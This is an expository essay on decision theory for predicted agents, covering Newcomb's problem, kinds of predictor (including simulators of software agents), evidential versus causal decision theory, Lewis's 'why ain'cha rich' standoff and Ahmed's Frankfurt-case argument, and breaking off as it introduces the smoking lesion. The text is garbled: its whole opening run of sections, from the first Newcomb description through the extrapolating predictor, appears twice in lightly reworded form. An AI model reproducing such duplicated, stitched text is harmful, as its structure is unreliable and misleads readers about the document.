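# Decision theory for agents that are predicted by their environment

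## Newcomb's problem and the kinds of predictor

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. In the simplest cases, the environment responds only to what the agent does, as when a gardener waters a plant and it grows. Other environments also respond to what someone expects the agent to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives self-driving cars as an example. If a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, other drivers cannot tell which it picked, and the careful days presumably turn out better because the car has fewer accidents and loses only a little time. But once drivers know that a model of car is always careful, they cut it off and refuse it right of way, so its journeys take much longer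 and some of the safety benefit disappears.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of an environment that predicts the agent. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and it keeps whatever is inside. A predictor had already examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but it does not know what the predictor forecast this time and cannot change what is in the boxes.

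| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem around 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a party, through a mutual friend at Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article that drew many replies. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that there is still no consensus on the answer. Researchers on learning algorithms have also taken up the problem; a recent example is *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

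Nozick's article set two principles of choice against each other. One is dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an option that does better than the alternatives in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, and the column is already settled, so by this principle the agent should take both boxes.

The other principle is to maximise expected utility, the average payoff weighted by how likely each outcome is. If an agent one-boxes, the predictor probably foresaw it, so the agent probably gets the million. For a predictor that the agent believes is 95 per cent reliable, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an expected utility of 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing still has the higher expected utility with a much less reliable predictor. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing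 is better on this measure when 1,000,000p exceeds 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p), which is true for any p above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal, a two-boxer himself, disagrees and thinks many people would still take one.

### Actions, policies and two senses of "depends on"

An *action* is a single thing the agent does, such as throwing rock in one round of rock-paper-scissors. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, one policy is to throw rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each.

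The textbook illustrates *expected utility* with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she does not, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

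Dominance reasoning would mislead a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she passes or fails, she is happier not having studied, so not studying dominates. The argument is wrong because studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is only safe when the states of the world are independent of the act, and in Newcomb's problem they are causally independent of it but not probabilistically independent.

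*Conditional probability* captures the evidential kind. The probability of S given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A. Suppose a bag holds two sorts of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. Before any toss, the chance of heads on the second is 0.5. The chance of two heads is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, so given heads on the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The chance rises because the first toss is evidence about which sort of coin was drawn, even though it has no effect on the second toss.

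A *causal graph* shows what influences what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here arrows run from the coin's bias to each of the two tosses, with no arrow between the tosses. An *intervention* sets one variable by hand and deletes the arrows leading into it. Suppose someone lays the coin down heads up instead of tossing it the first time. Its face now carries no information about the bias, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5 again.

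In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition when the predictor examines it has one arrow to the prediction, which determines the contents of the box, and another to the action. The action and the contents together determine the payoff, but no arrow runs from the action to the contents. Someone who learns that the agent one-boxed can infer its disposition from the action, and a full box from the disposition. Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, so it one-boxes. Intervening on the action removes the arrow from the disposition to the action, so the chance of a full box is the same under either choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, so it two-boxes.

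### What different predictors can foresee

The analysis so far does not depend on how the predictor works. This changes when the agent can randomise, because "what the agent will do" may then mean either its policy or the action that the policy happens to produce.

**A predictor with a stated accuracy.** Most versions of the problem say only that the predictor forecasts the action itself and is right with probability p, whichever action the agent takes. Each action then has a fixed average payoff, and Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary decision model, in which the environment responds only to actions, can represent the case.

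This description works less well if the agent has a coin that nobody can predict. Neal imagines a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart perfectly, and forecasts the likelier action for each, is right about 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers. Yet a person who has settled on the 0.8 policy can work out that the opaque box is full. That person knows the forecast will be right if the coin comes up "one box" and wrong if it comes up "both". The predictor's overall accuracy is still 0.8, but the agent can no longer learn anything about the box from the action. Nozick avoided the difficulty by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. Neal finds this rule unmotivated, since people sensibly randomise in ordinary games.

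**Some predictors know an agent's policy but not the outcome of its random draws.** *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a player who can pay to inspect an opponent's robot before playing against it. If the robot plays rock-paper-scissors using an internal random number generator, with a one-third chance of each throw, inspection reveals only those probabilities and doesn't help the player win the next round. Inspection would be very useful against a robot that throws rock 90 per cent of the time. If the robot's policy is deterministic, inspection reveals exactly what it will do.

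In Newcomb's problem, such a predictor needs a rule for agents who randomize their choice. Neal reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has the predictor fill the opaque box with the same probability that the agent one-boxes. If the agent flips a fair coin, the predictor matches its action only half the time, which is no better than guessing. But the agent has not escaped prediction, because the chance that the box contains a million still equals its probability of one-boxing. In a comment on his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson made the related point that quantum randomness in the brain would not dissolve the paradox, since the predictor only needs to calculate the probabilities of the choices.

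This is a fairly natural assumption for software. A program can behave in a way that looks random even though anyone with its source code knows the distribution it draws from. Bell and colleagues note that when the code is too complicated to read the probabilities off, a predictor can estimate them by running the program many times.

**A predictor that simulates the agent and knows its random seed** can reproduce the agent's random choices. Programs usually get their "random" numbers from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long irregular sequence, so a copy of the program run with the same inputs and seed makes the same choices. This predictor wins every round against the robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. An unpredictable physical source of randomness would defeat it, but only if the agent consults that source after the inspection.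 Kovařík and colleagues show this with an owner who chooses at random among three robots, one that throws only rock, one only paper and one only scissors. Either sort of inspection then reveals the throw, because the owner has already made the random choice.

Neal argues that perfect prediction of this sort is feasible for an artificial agent in an artificial environment, since digital computers allow exact copying, but not for a human being, even in principle. Quantum physics forbids copying an unknown state exactly, and some people's choices may depend on details small enough for an imperfect copy to get wrong.

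Simulation also lets a predictor find out what the agent would do in situations that never occur. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of environments built on this idea. In one of them, the agent walks through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gains 1 if it pushes and loses 1 if it does not. In a room without one, the environment runs a copy of the agent in the same room with a button added, and the real agent loses 1 if the copy pushes and gains 1 if it does not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per room and never pushing averages +0.5, even though pushing earns more in any room that has a button. The simulation does not alter the real agent, so the agent has no memory of it from which to learn the rule.

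**A predictor that extrapolates from past choices.** This kind of predictor needs only records of what the agent, or others like it, did before, and no access to the agent's workings. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson describes a crude example, a small program that guesses which of two keys a person will press next. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, mostly because people alternate too much when they try to be random. Aaronson could not beat it even though he knew how it worked, but one student held it to 50 per cent.

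Something similar may work for Newcomb's problem. Neal re-examines a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a program had analysed their answers to earlier questions and filled a box accordingly. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for others. An accuracy slightly above 50 per cent would be enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

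An extrapolating predictor misses departures from the record, such as a change of mind or a person unlike the others in their category. Its predictions are also easy to work out. In a story Neal takes from the literature, a contestant's only interview question was whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that her classmates overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, and Neal concludes, I think rightly, that she does not face Newcomb's problem.

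## Newcomb's problem and the kinds of predictor

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will cause. In the simplest cases, the environment responds only to what the agent does, as when a gardener waters a plant and it grows. Other environments also respond to what someone expects the agent to do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. If a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, other drivers cannot tell which it picked, and the careful days presumably go better, with fewer accidents and only a little lost time. But once drivers know that a model of car is always careful, they cut it off and refuse it right of way, so its journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit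 disappears.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of an environment that predicts the agent. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent's choice cannot change the contents now. The agent knows these rules and that the predictor is usually right, but not what the predictor forecast this time.

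| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb, of the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend at Princeton, at what he called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article that drew many replies. Philosophers still disagree on the answer (Neal, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, 2026). Researchers on learning algorithms have also studied the problem, recently in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

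In Nozick's article, two principles of choice conflict. One is dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one option over another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, and the agent cannot change the column, so by this principle the agent should take both boxes.

The other principle is to maximise expected utility, the average payoff weighted by how likely each outcome is. If an agent one-boxes, the predictor probably foresaw it, so the agent probably gets the million. For a predictor whom the agent trusts at 95 per cent, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an average payoff of 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing. A much less accurate predictor would still favour one-boxing. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing has the higher average when 1,000,000p exceeds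 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p), which is when p is above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one.

### Actions, policies and two senses of "depends on"

An *action* is a single thing the agent does, such as throwing rock in one round of rock-paper-scissors. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, one policy is to throw rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each.

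A student deciding whether to study for an exam illustrates *expected utility*. In the textbook's figures, if she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8; if she does not, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

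Dominance reasoning would mislead a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she passes, she is happier not to have studied, and the same is true if she fails, so not studying is better in both cases. The argument fails because studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is only safe when the states of the world are independent of the act, and "independent" can mean either that the act is no evidence about the state or that it has no influence on it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction but has no influence on it, so the states are independent of the act only in the second sense.

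*Conditional probability* captures the evidential sense. The probability of S given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A. For example, suppose half the coins in a bag land heads nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. Before any toss, the chance of heads on either toss is 0.5. The chance of two heads is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, so given heads on the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The chance rises because the first toss is evidence about which kind of coin was drawn, even though it has no effect on the second toss.

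A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, an arrow runs from the coin's bias to each of the two tosses, and no arrow connects the tosses. An *intervention* sets one variable directly and deletes the arrows leading into it. Suppose that instead of tossing the coin the first time, someone lays it down heads up. Its face now carries no information about the bias, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5 again.

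The graph of Newcomb's problem has the same shape. Arrows run from the agent's disposition at the time of the examination to both the forecast and the action. The forecast determines the contents of the box, and the contents and the action together determine the payoff, but no arrow runs from the action to the contents. Someone who learns that the agent one-boxed can infer its disposition, and from that infer that the box is full. An intervention on the action removes the arrow from the disposition to the action, so the chance of a full box is the same under either choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which picks the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, therefore one-boxes. Causal decision theory (CDT), which picks the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, two-boxes.

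### What different predictors can foresee

The analysis so far does not depend on how the predictor works. This begins to matter when the agent can randomise, because "what the agent will do" may then mean either its policy or the action that the policy happens to produce.

Most versions of the problem specify only the predictor's success rate. The predictor forecasts the action itself and is right with probability p, whichever action the agent takes. Each action then has a fixed average payoff, and Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary decision model, in which the environment responds only to actions, can represent these versions.

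This description can mislead if the agent has a coin that nobody can predict. Neal imagines a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart perfectly, and forecasts the likelier action for each, is right 80 per cent of the time about one-boxers and 80 per cent of the time about two-boxers. But a person who has settled on the 0.8 policy can work out that the opaque box is full, and so knows that the forecast is right if the coin comes up "one box" and wrong if it comes up "both". The predictor's overall accuracy is still 0.8, but the action no longer gives the agent any evidence about what is in the box. Nozick avoided the difficulty by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. Neal finds this rule unmotivated, since people sensibly randomise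 in ordinary games.

Other predictors know the probabilities in an agent's policy but not which action will be drawn. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a player who can pay to inspect an opponent's robot before playing against it. If the robot plays rock-paper-scissors by using an internal random number generator to choose each throw with probability one third, inspection reveals only those probabilities and doesn't help the player win the next round. Inspection would be very useful against a robot that throws rock 90 per cent of the time, and it would reveal the exact throw if the robot's policy were deterministic.

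In Newcomb's problem, a predictor of this kind needs a rule for agents who choose at random. Neal reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has the predictor fill the opaque box with the same probability with which the agent one-boxes. If the agent decides by flipping a fair coin, the forecast is right only half the time, no better than guessing. But the agent has not escaped prediction, because the chance that the box contains a million still exactly equals its probability of one-boxing. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson replied to a reader of his blog that quantum randomness in the brain would not dissolve the paradox either, since the predictor only needs to calculate the probabilities of the choices.

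This assumption is fairly natural for software. A program's behavior can look random even though anyone with its source code knows the distribution it draws from. Bell and colleagues note that if the code is too complicated for that, a predictor can still estimate the probabilities by sampling.

A predictor that simulates the agent and also knows its random seed can do better. Programs usually get their "random" numbers from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long irregular sequence. A predictor with a copy of the program, the same inputs and the same seed can reproduce the agent's random choices, so it beats the one-third-each robot in every round. An unpredictable physical source of randomness would prevent this, but only if the agent consults it after the inspection. Kovařík and colleagues describe an owner who chooses at random among three robots, one for each throw.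 Because the random choice is made before the inspection, a predictor that knows the chosen robot's probabilities also knows its throw.

Neal argues that this sort of perfect prediction is easy when the agent and its environment are artificial, since digital computers allow exact copying. It is impossible even in principle when the agent is human, because quantum physics rules out copying an unknown state exactly, and some people's choices may depend on details so small that an imperfect copy would get them wrong.

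Simulation also lets a predictor find out what the agent would do in situations that never occur. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of environments based on this idea. In one of them, the agent walks through rooms, about a quarter of which contain a button. The agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it does not. In a room without a button, the environment runs a copy of the agent as if there were one, and the real agent loses 1 if the copy pushes and gains 1 if it does not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per room and never pushing averages +0.5, even though pushing gives the higher reward in every room that has a button. The simulation does not change the real agent, so the agent has no memory of it from which to learn the rule.

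Finally, a predictor may have no access to the agent's workings and extrapolate only from what the agent, or others like it, did before. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 18* describes a crude predictor of this kind, a small program that guesses which of two keys a person will press next. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, largely because people alternate too much when they try to be random. Aaronson could not beat it even though he knew how it worked, but one student held it to 50 per cent.

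Something similar may work for Newcomb's problem. Neal re-examines an experiment from 1992 in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly identified 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for new participants. EDT and CDT would disagree even if the rule were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

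An extrapolating predictor misses whatever departs from its record, such as a change of mind or a person unlike the others in their category. People can also sometimes work out what it predicted. In a story that Neal takes from the literature, a contestant's only interview question was whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, and by Neal's criteria she does not face Newcomb's problem. Repeated play also spoils the problem. If today's choice is added to the record used for tomorrow's prediction, one-boxing today helps to cause a full box tomorrow, so an agent following CDT also has a reason to one-box.

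### The value of an action and the value of a policy

Bell and colleagues give a small version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor responds to the agent's policy. The transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to one-box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x.

Two quantities describe the agent's position. Write q(a, π) for the expected payoff of action a when the agent's policy, which the environment responds to, is π. Write V(π) for the expected payoff of following π, which is the average of q(a, π) weighted by how often π takes each action. One-boxing yields 10 with probability x and otherwise nothing, and two-boxing yields 5 more in either case, so

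q(one, π) = 10x

q(two, π) = 5 + 10x

V(π) = x · 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

| x | q(one, π) | q(two, π) | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is better by exactly 5 in every row, so it is the better action whatever the agent's policy. But V keeps rising as x increases, so the best policy is to one-box every time. Raising x by 0.1 moves a tenth of the agent's choices from two-boxing to one-boxing, which lowers V by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. It also makes the predictor fill the box more often, which adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the payoff of both actions, so V rises by 0.5 overall.

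This cannot happen in an ordinary environment, because q(a, π) is the same number for every π in a one-off choice. V is then a weighted average of fixed numbers, and the best policy puts all its weight on the action with the largest one. With a predictor, the 15 in the bottom row is the actual payoff of two-boxing under a policy that never two-boxes, but no policy earns 15 on average. If an agent began to collect it regularly, its x would be lower and the predictor would fill the box less often.

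The self-driving car case has the same structure. For any fixed reputation, the careful manoeuvre may be the better choice on a given occasion, but a reputation for always making it does more harm than good.

To see how much of this is due to the predictor's ignorance of the draw, suppose it knows the random seed instead. With the same payoffs, it fills the box exactly when the agent is going to one-box. One-boxing then always yields 10 and two-boxing 5, whatever x is, so q ranks one-boxing higher by 5, where before it ranked it lower by 5. But the average payoff V is still 10x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 5x. If the predictor knows only the policy, the policy *screens off* the action from the prediction, because the draw gives no further information about the box once x is known. The action and the box's contents remain linked if the predictor also knows the draw.

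## Evidential and causal arguments for one box or two

EDT and CDT both score an action by averaging its payoffs over the possible states of the world. They differ in the probabilities they use as weights. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s. In Newcomb's problem the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its standard form in 1965, and the simplest version of CDT changes one term of it:

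EDT score of a = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT score of a = Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

The sum runs over all the states. P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent takes the action, and P(s) is its probability without that assumption. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes the dispute as one about belief. Defenders of CDT hold that an action under the agent's control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action cannot affect. Defenders of EDT answer that if agents are more likely to take the action in one state than in another, the action is information about the state, regardless of the causal relation between them.

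### The two calculations

If the predictor is right with probability p whichever action the agent takes, the EDT score is 1,000,000p for one-boxing and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p for two-boxing. One-boxing therefore scores higher when p exceeds 0.5005.

| p | EDT score of one-boxing | EDT score of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 |
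| 0.95 | 950,000 | 51,000 |

The threshold is so low because the sure $1,000 is only a thousandth of the million. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis stated more generally that EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. The predictor need not be good at spotting two-boxers. If the box is full for 90 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers, the predictor is wrong about most two-boxers, but EDT still values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $801,000.

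For CDT, let c be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the box is full. One-boxing scores 1,000,000c. Two-boxing scores 1,001,000c + 1,000(1 − c), which is 1,000,000c + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of c. An agent that expects to two-box should have a low c if it trusts the predictor, but c cancels out of the comparison. (It does not cancel in problems where each choice looks worse once the agent expects to make it.)

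The CDT formula requires states that are causally independent of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* redraws the table with the columns "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Two-boxing no longer dominates, since it pays $1,000 if the prediction is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Using p and 1 − p as the probabilities of these states in the CDT formula would reproduce the EDT scores. But the states are not causally independent of the action, because once the prediction has been made, the agent's choice determines whether it was right.

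Causal decision theorists have therefore tried to say exactly what P(s) should range over. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, compares their answers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) followed a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker and used the probabilities of "would" statements. If O is an outcome worth u(O), and A □→ O abbreviates "if the agent did A, O would result", then the score of A is

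Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O)

This formula requires a fact about what would result from each option, and there may be no such fact about an untossed coin. Suppose someone can pay $100 for a ticket that returns $1 on heads. If neither "the buyer would lose $99" nor "the buyer would lose $100" is true, both statements get probability zero. Buying then scores zero, the same as not buying, so the formula permits a bet that is sure to lose at least $99.

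Lewis (1981) avoided this with *dependency hypotheses*. Each hypothesis K fully describes how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does, though it may specify only the chances of outcomes. The score of an act A is Σ P(K) · u(A, K). Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. In one, the box is full and the agent chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. In the other, the box is empty and the agent chooses between nothing and $1,000. James Joyce (1999) used a more general method called imaging. To evaluate A, the agent takes the probability it gives to each possible world where it does not do A and moves it to nearby worlds where it does. Causal relations guide which worlds count as nearby, so probability on a world with a full box moves only to other worlds with a full box. The three formulas can give different values when the facts about chance are unsettled, but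 all of them recommend two-boxing.

### The causal argument and the objections to its premises

The case for two-boxing does not need the formulas. It has three premises:

1. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.
2. The agent's choice has no effect on what the predictor did.
3. More money is better, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

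The agent should therefore take both boxes. In a review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow describes a version of the problem that shows the argument's appeal. You hold an envelope containing a cheque that is yours to keep. An evil genius asks whether you want to give her £1,000. Years ago she predicted your answer, and she wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she expected you to pay and for £1,000 if she did not. Paying her looks pointless, since you already have the cheque.

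Everyone accepts that the contents of the boxes are already settled, but the philosopher Terence Horgan denied that the agent should hold them fixed when choosing. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes his argument, which starts from the fact that the agent knows before choosing that the prediction will match the act. If the predictor never errs, the agent cannot make the prediction false, so the two cells of the payoff table where act and prediction differ can be ignored. The agent then chooses between a million and a thousand. Horgan's early papers defended this argument with "backtracking" conditionals, which revise the past to fit a supposed present, as in "if the match hadn't lit, it wouldn't have been struck". On that reading, if the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it.

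Lewis replied that only ordinary conditionals, which hold the past fixed, should guide choice. Howard Sobel made a similar point about the infallible predictor, arguing that a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 would still have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. *Two-boxing is irrational* contests this reading of the conditionals. An undecided agent can reasonably think "if I one-box I will get a million, and if I two-box I will get a thousand". Yet Gibbard and Harper must count as false the corresponding "would" statement about the act the agent will not perform. Horgan eventually called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", because he could not show that one-boxing was the only rational choice.

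Price and Liu, in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, question the premise that the choice does not affect the contents of the boxes, as Nozick had done in 1969. They defend the view that causation partly reflects the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Roughly, C causes E if bringing about C would be a sensible way to get E. If one-boxing is a sensible way to get the million, then it causes the million to be there, and CDT recommends one-boxing too. A causalist can answer that causation is objective and does not run backwards here. Price and Liu reply that it is then mysterious why objective causation should decide what is rational. Spencer suggests an answer in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a book that includes an essay by Price and Liu. A rational agent maximises the value it expects its option actually to have, and an option's actual value is what would result from choosing it.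 Causation then matters because it determines what would result. This seems a reasonable answer, although the dispute then returns to how to read "would".

Nobody denies that more money is better, or that two-boxing yields more money in each column of the payoff table. The dispute is over whether an act that is better in each state is therefore better overall. Causalists accept this inference whenever the act has no influence on the state. Evidentialists also require that the act be no evidence about the state, so they reject the inference in Newcomb's problem, where the choice is evidence of what was predicted.

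This restriction has a drawback. Once an EDT agent sees what is in the opaque box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes whatever it sees. Suppose the predictor is 95 per cent reliable whether or not the agent looks. Under EDT, the expected value of looking first is $51,000 and that of one-boxing without looking is $950,000, so the agent would pay up to $899,000 to avoid free information about the contents. A CDT agent would not pay to stay ignorant here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

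### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers typically leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, and everybody can foresee this. Lewis made the taunt famous: if two-boxers are so smart, why ain't they rich? According to Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, this is the only argument for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in his book defending EDT.

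Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, the predictor had already reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. Gibbard and Harper had drawn the same conclusion, that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality richly. Lewis preferred to say "pre-reward", since the irrational act does not cause the reward.

Lewis did not think this should persuade a one-boxer. To show that the moral is neutral, he would have needed a matching problem in which a predictor openly rewards choices that are irrational by EDT's standard, and he proved that no such problem is possible. Suppose the predictor leaves a million only for agents it expects to make the EDT-irrational choice. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, which makes it rational by EDT's standard. The same contradiction follows if the irrational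 choice is two-boxing. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and one-boxing is irrational, which contradicts the assumption. EDT agents can end up poor by surprise, but not because of a reward scheme of this kind that they understand. Lewis called the result a standoff.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* includes a dialogue in which agreeing on the facts does little to settle which choice is rational. Erica took one box and Chloe took both. They agree that Erica would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both boxes, but Erica still thinks she chose well.

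A more developed causalist reply is that a fair comparison should match people by their opportunities, which Spencer explains reverses the result. Two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 and nothing if it is empty. Ahmed agrees that opportunities matter, but he counts an outcome as an opportunity for an agent if the agent's confidence in it varies with what the agent intends to do. Everyone facing a fallible predictor then has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are richer on average. Spencer objects that on this account we could improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them about what hard work will bring. That objection looks sound to the extent that "opportunity" is meant to describe the agent's situation and not its beliefs.

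Ahmed's second argument in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019) does not depend on his definition. It starts from a case in the free will debate. A neurosurgeon, Black, wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a brain pattern that must occur before Jones can choose to vote for McCain. If the pattern occurs, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. It never occurs, so Black does nothing, and Jones votes for Obama. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though nobody interfered.

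Ahmed then changes what the buttons do. Pressing O pays Jones $1,000, and pressing M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that must come before pressing M, Black adds $1,000,000 to each button's payoff. Jones knows all this, presses O and gets $1,000. Pressing M is one-boxing and pressing O is two-boxing. Nothing prevented Jones from pressing M. But by the reasoning about the election, Black's arrangements left him no opportunity to press M without getting the million. So Jones had an opportunity to get the million, and he can't excuse getting only $1,000 by saying that he lacked one.

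The conclusion is conditional, as Ahmed says. A two-boxer can avoid it by holding that Jones could have voted for McCain, which is a drawback only for people who find the usual verdict on the election case convincing. Causalists can also concede that it would be wise to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast, while insisting that taking only one box is a mistake at the time of choosing.

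### Two cases against EDT

If one-boxing is right because it is evidence of a good outcome, the same reasoning should hold in other cases. The standard test case is the *smoking lesion*. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking and lung disease might have a common cause. Suppose he was right, and an inborn lesion causes both the disease and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone would enjoy smoking but cares much more about their health. Should they smoke?

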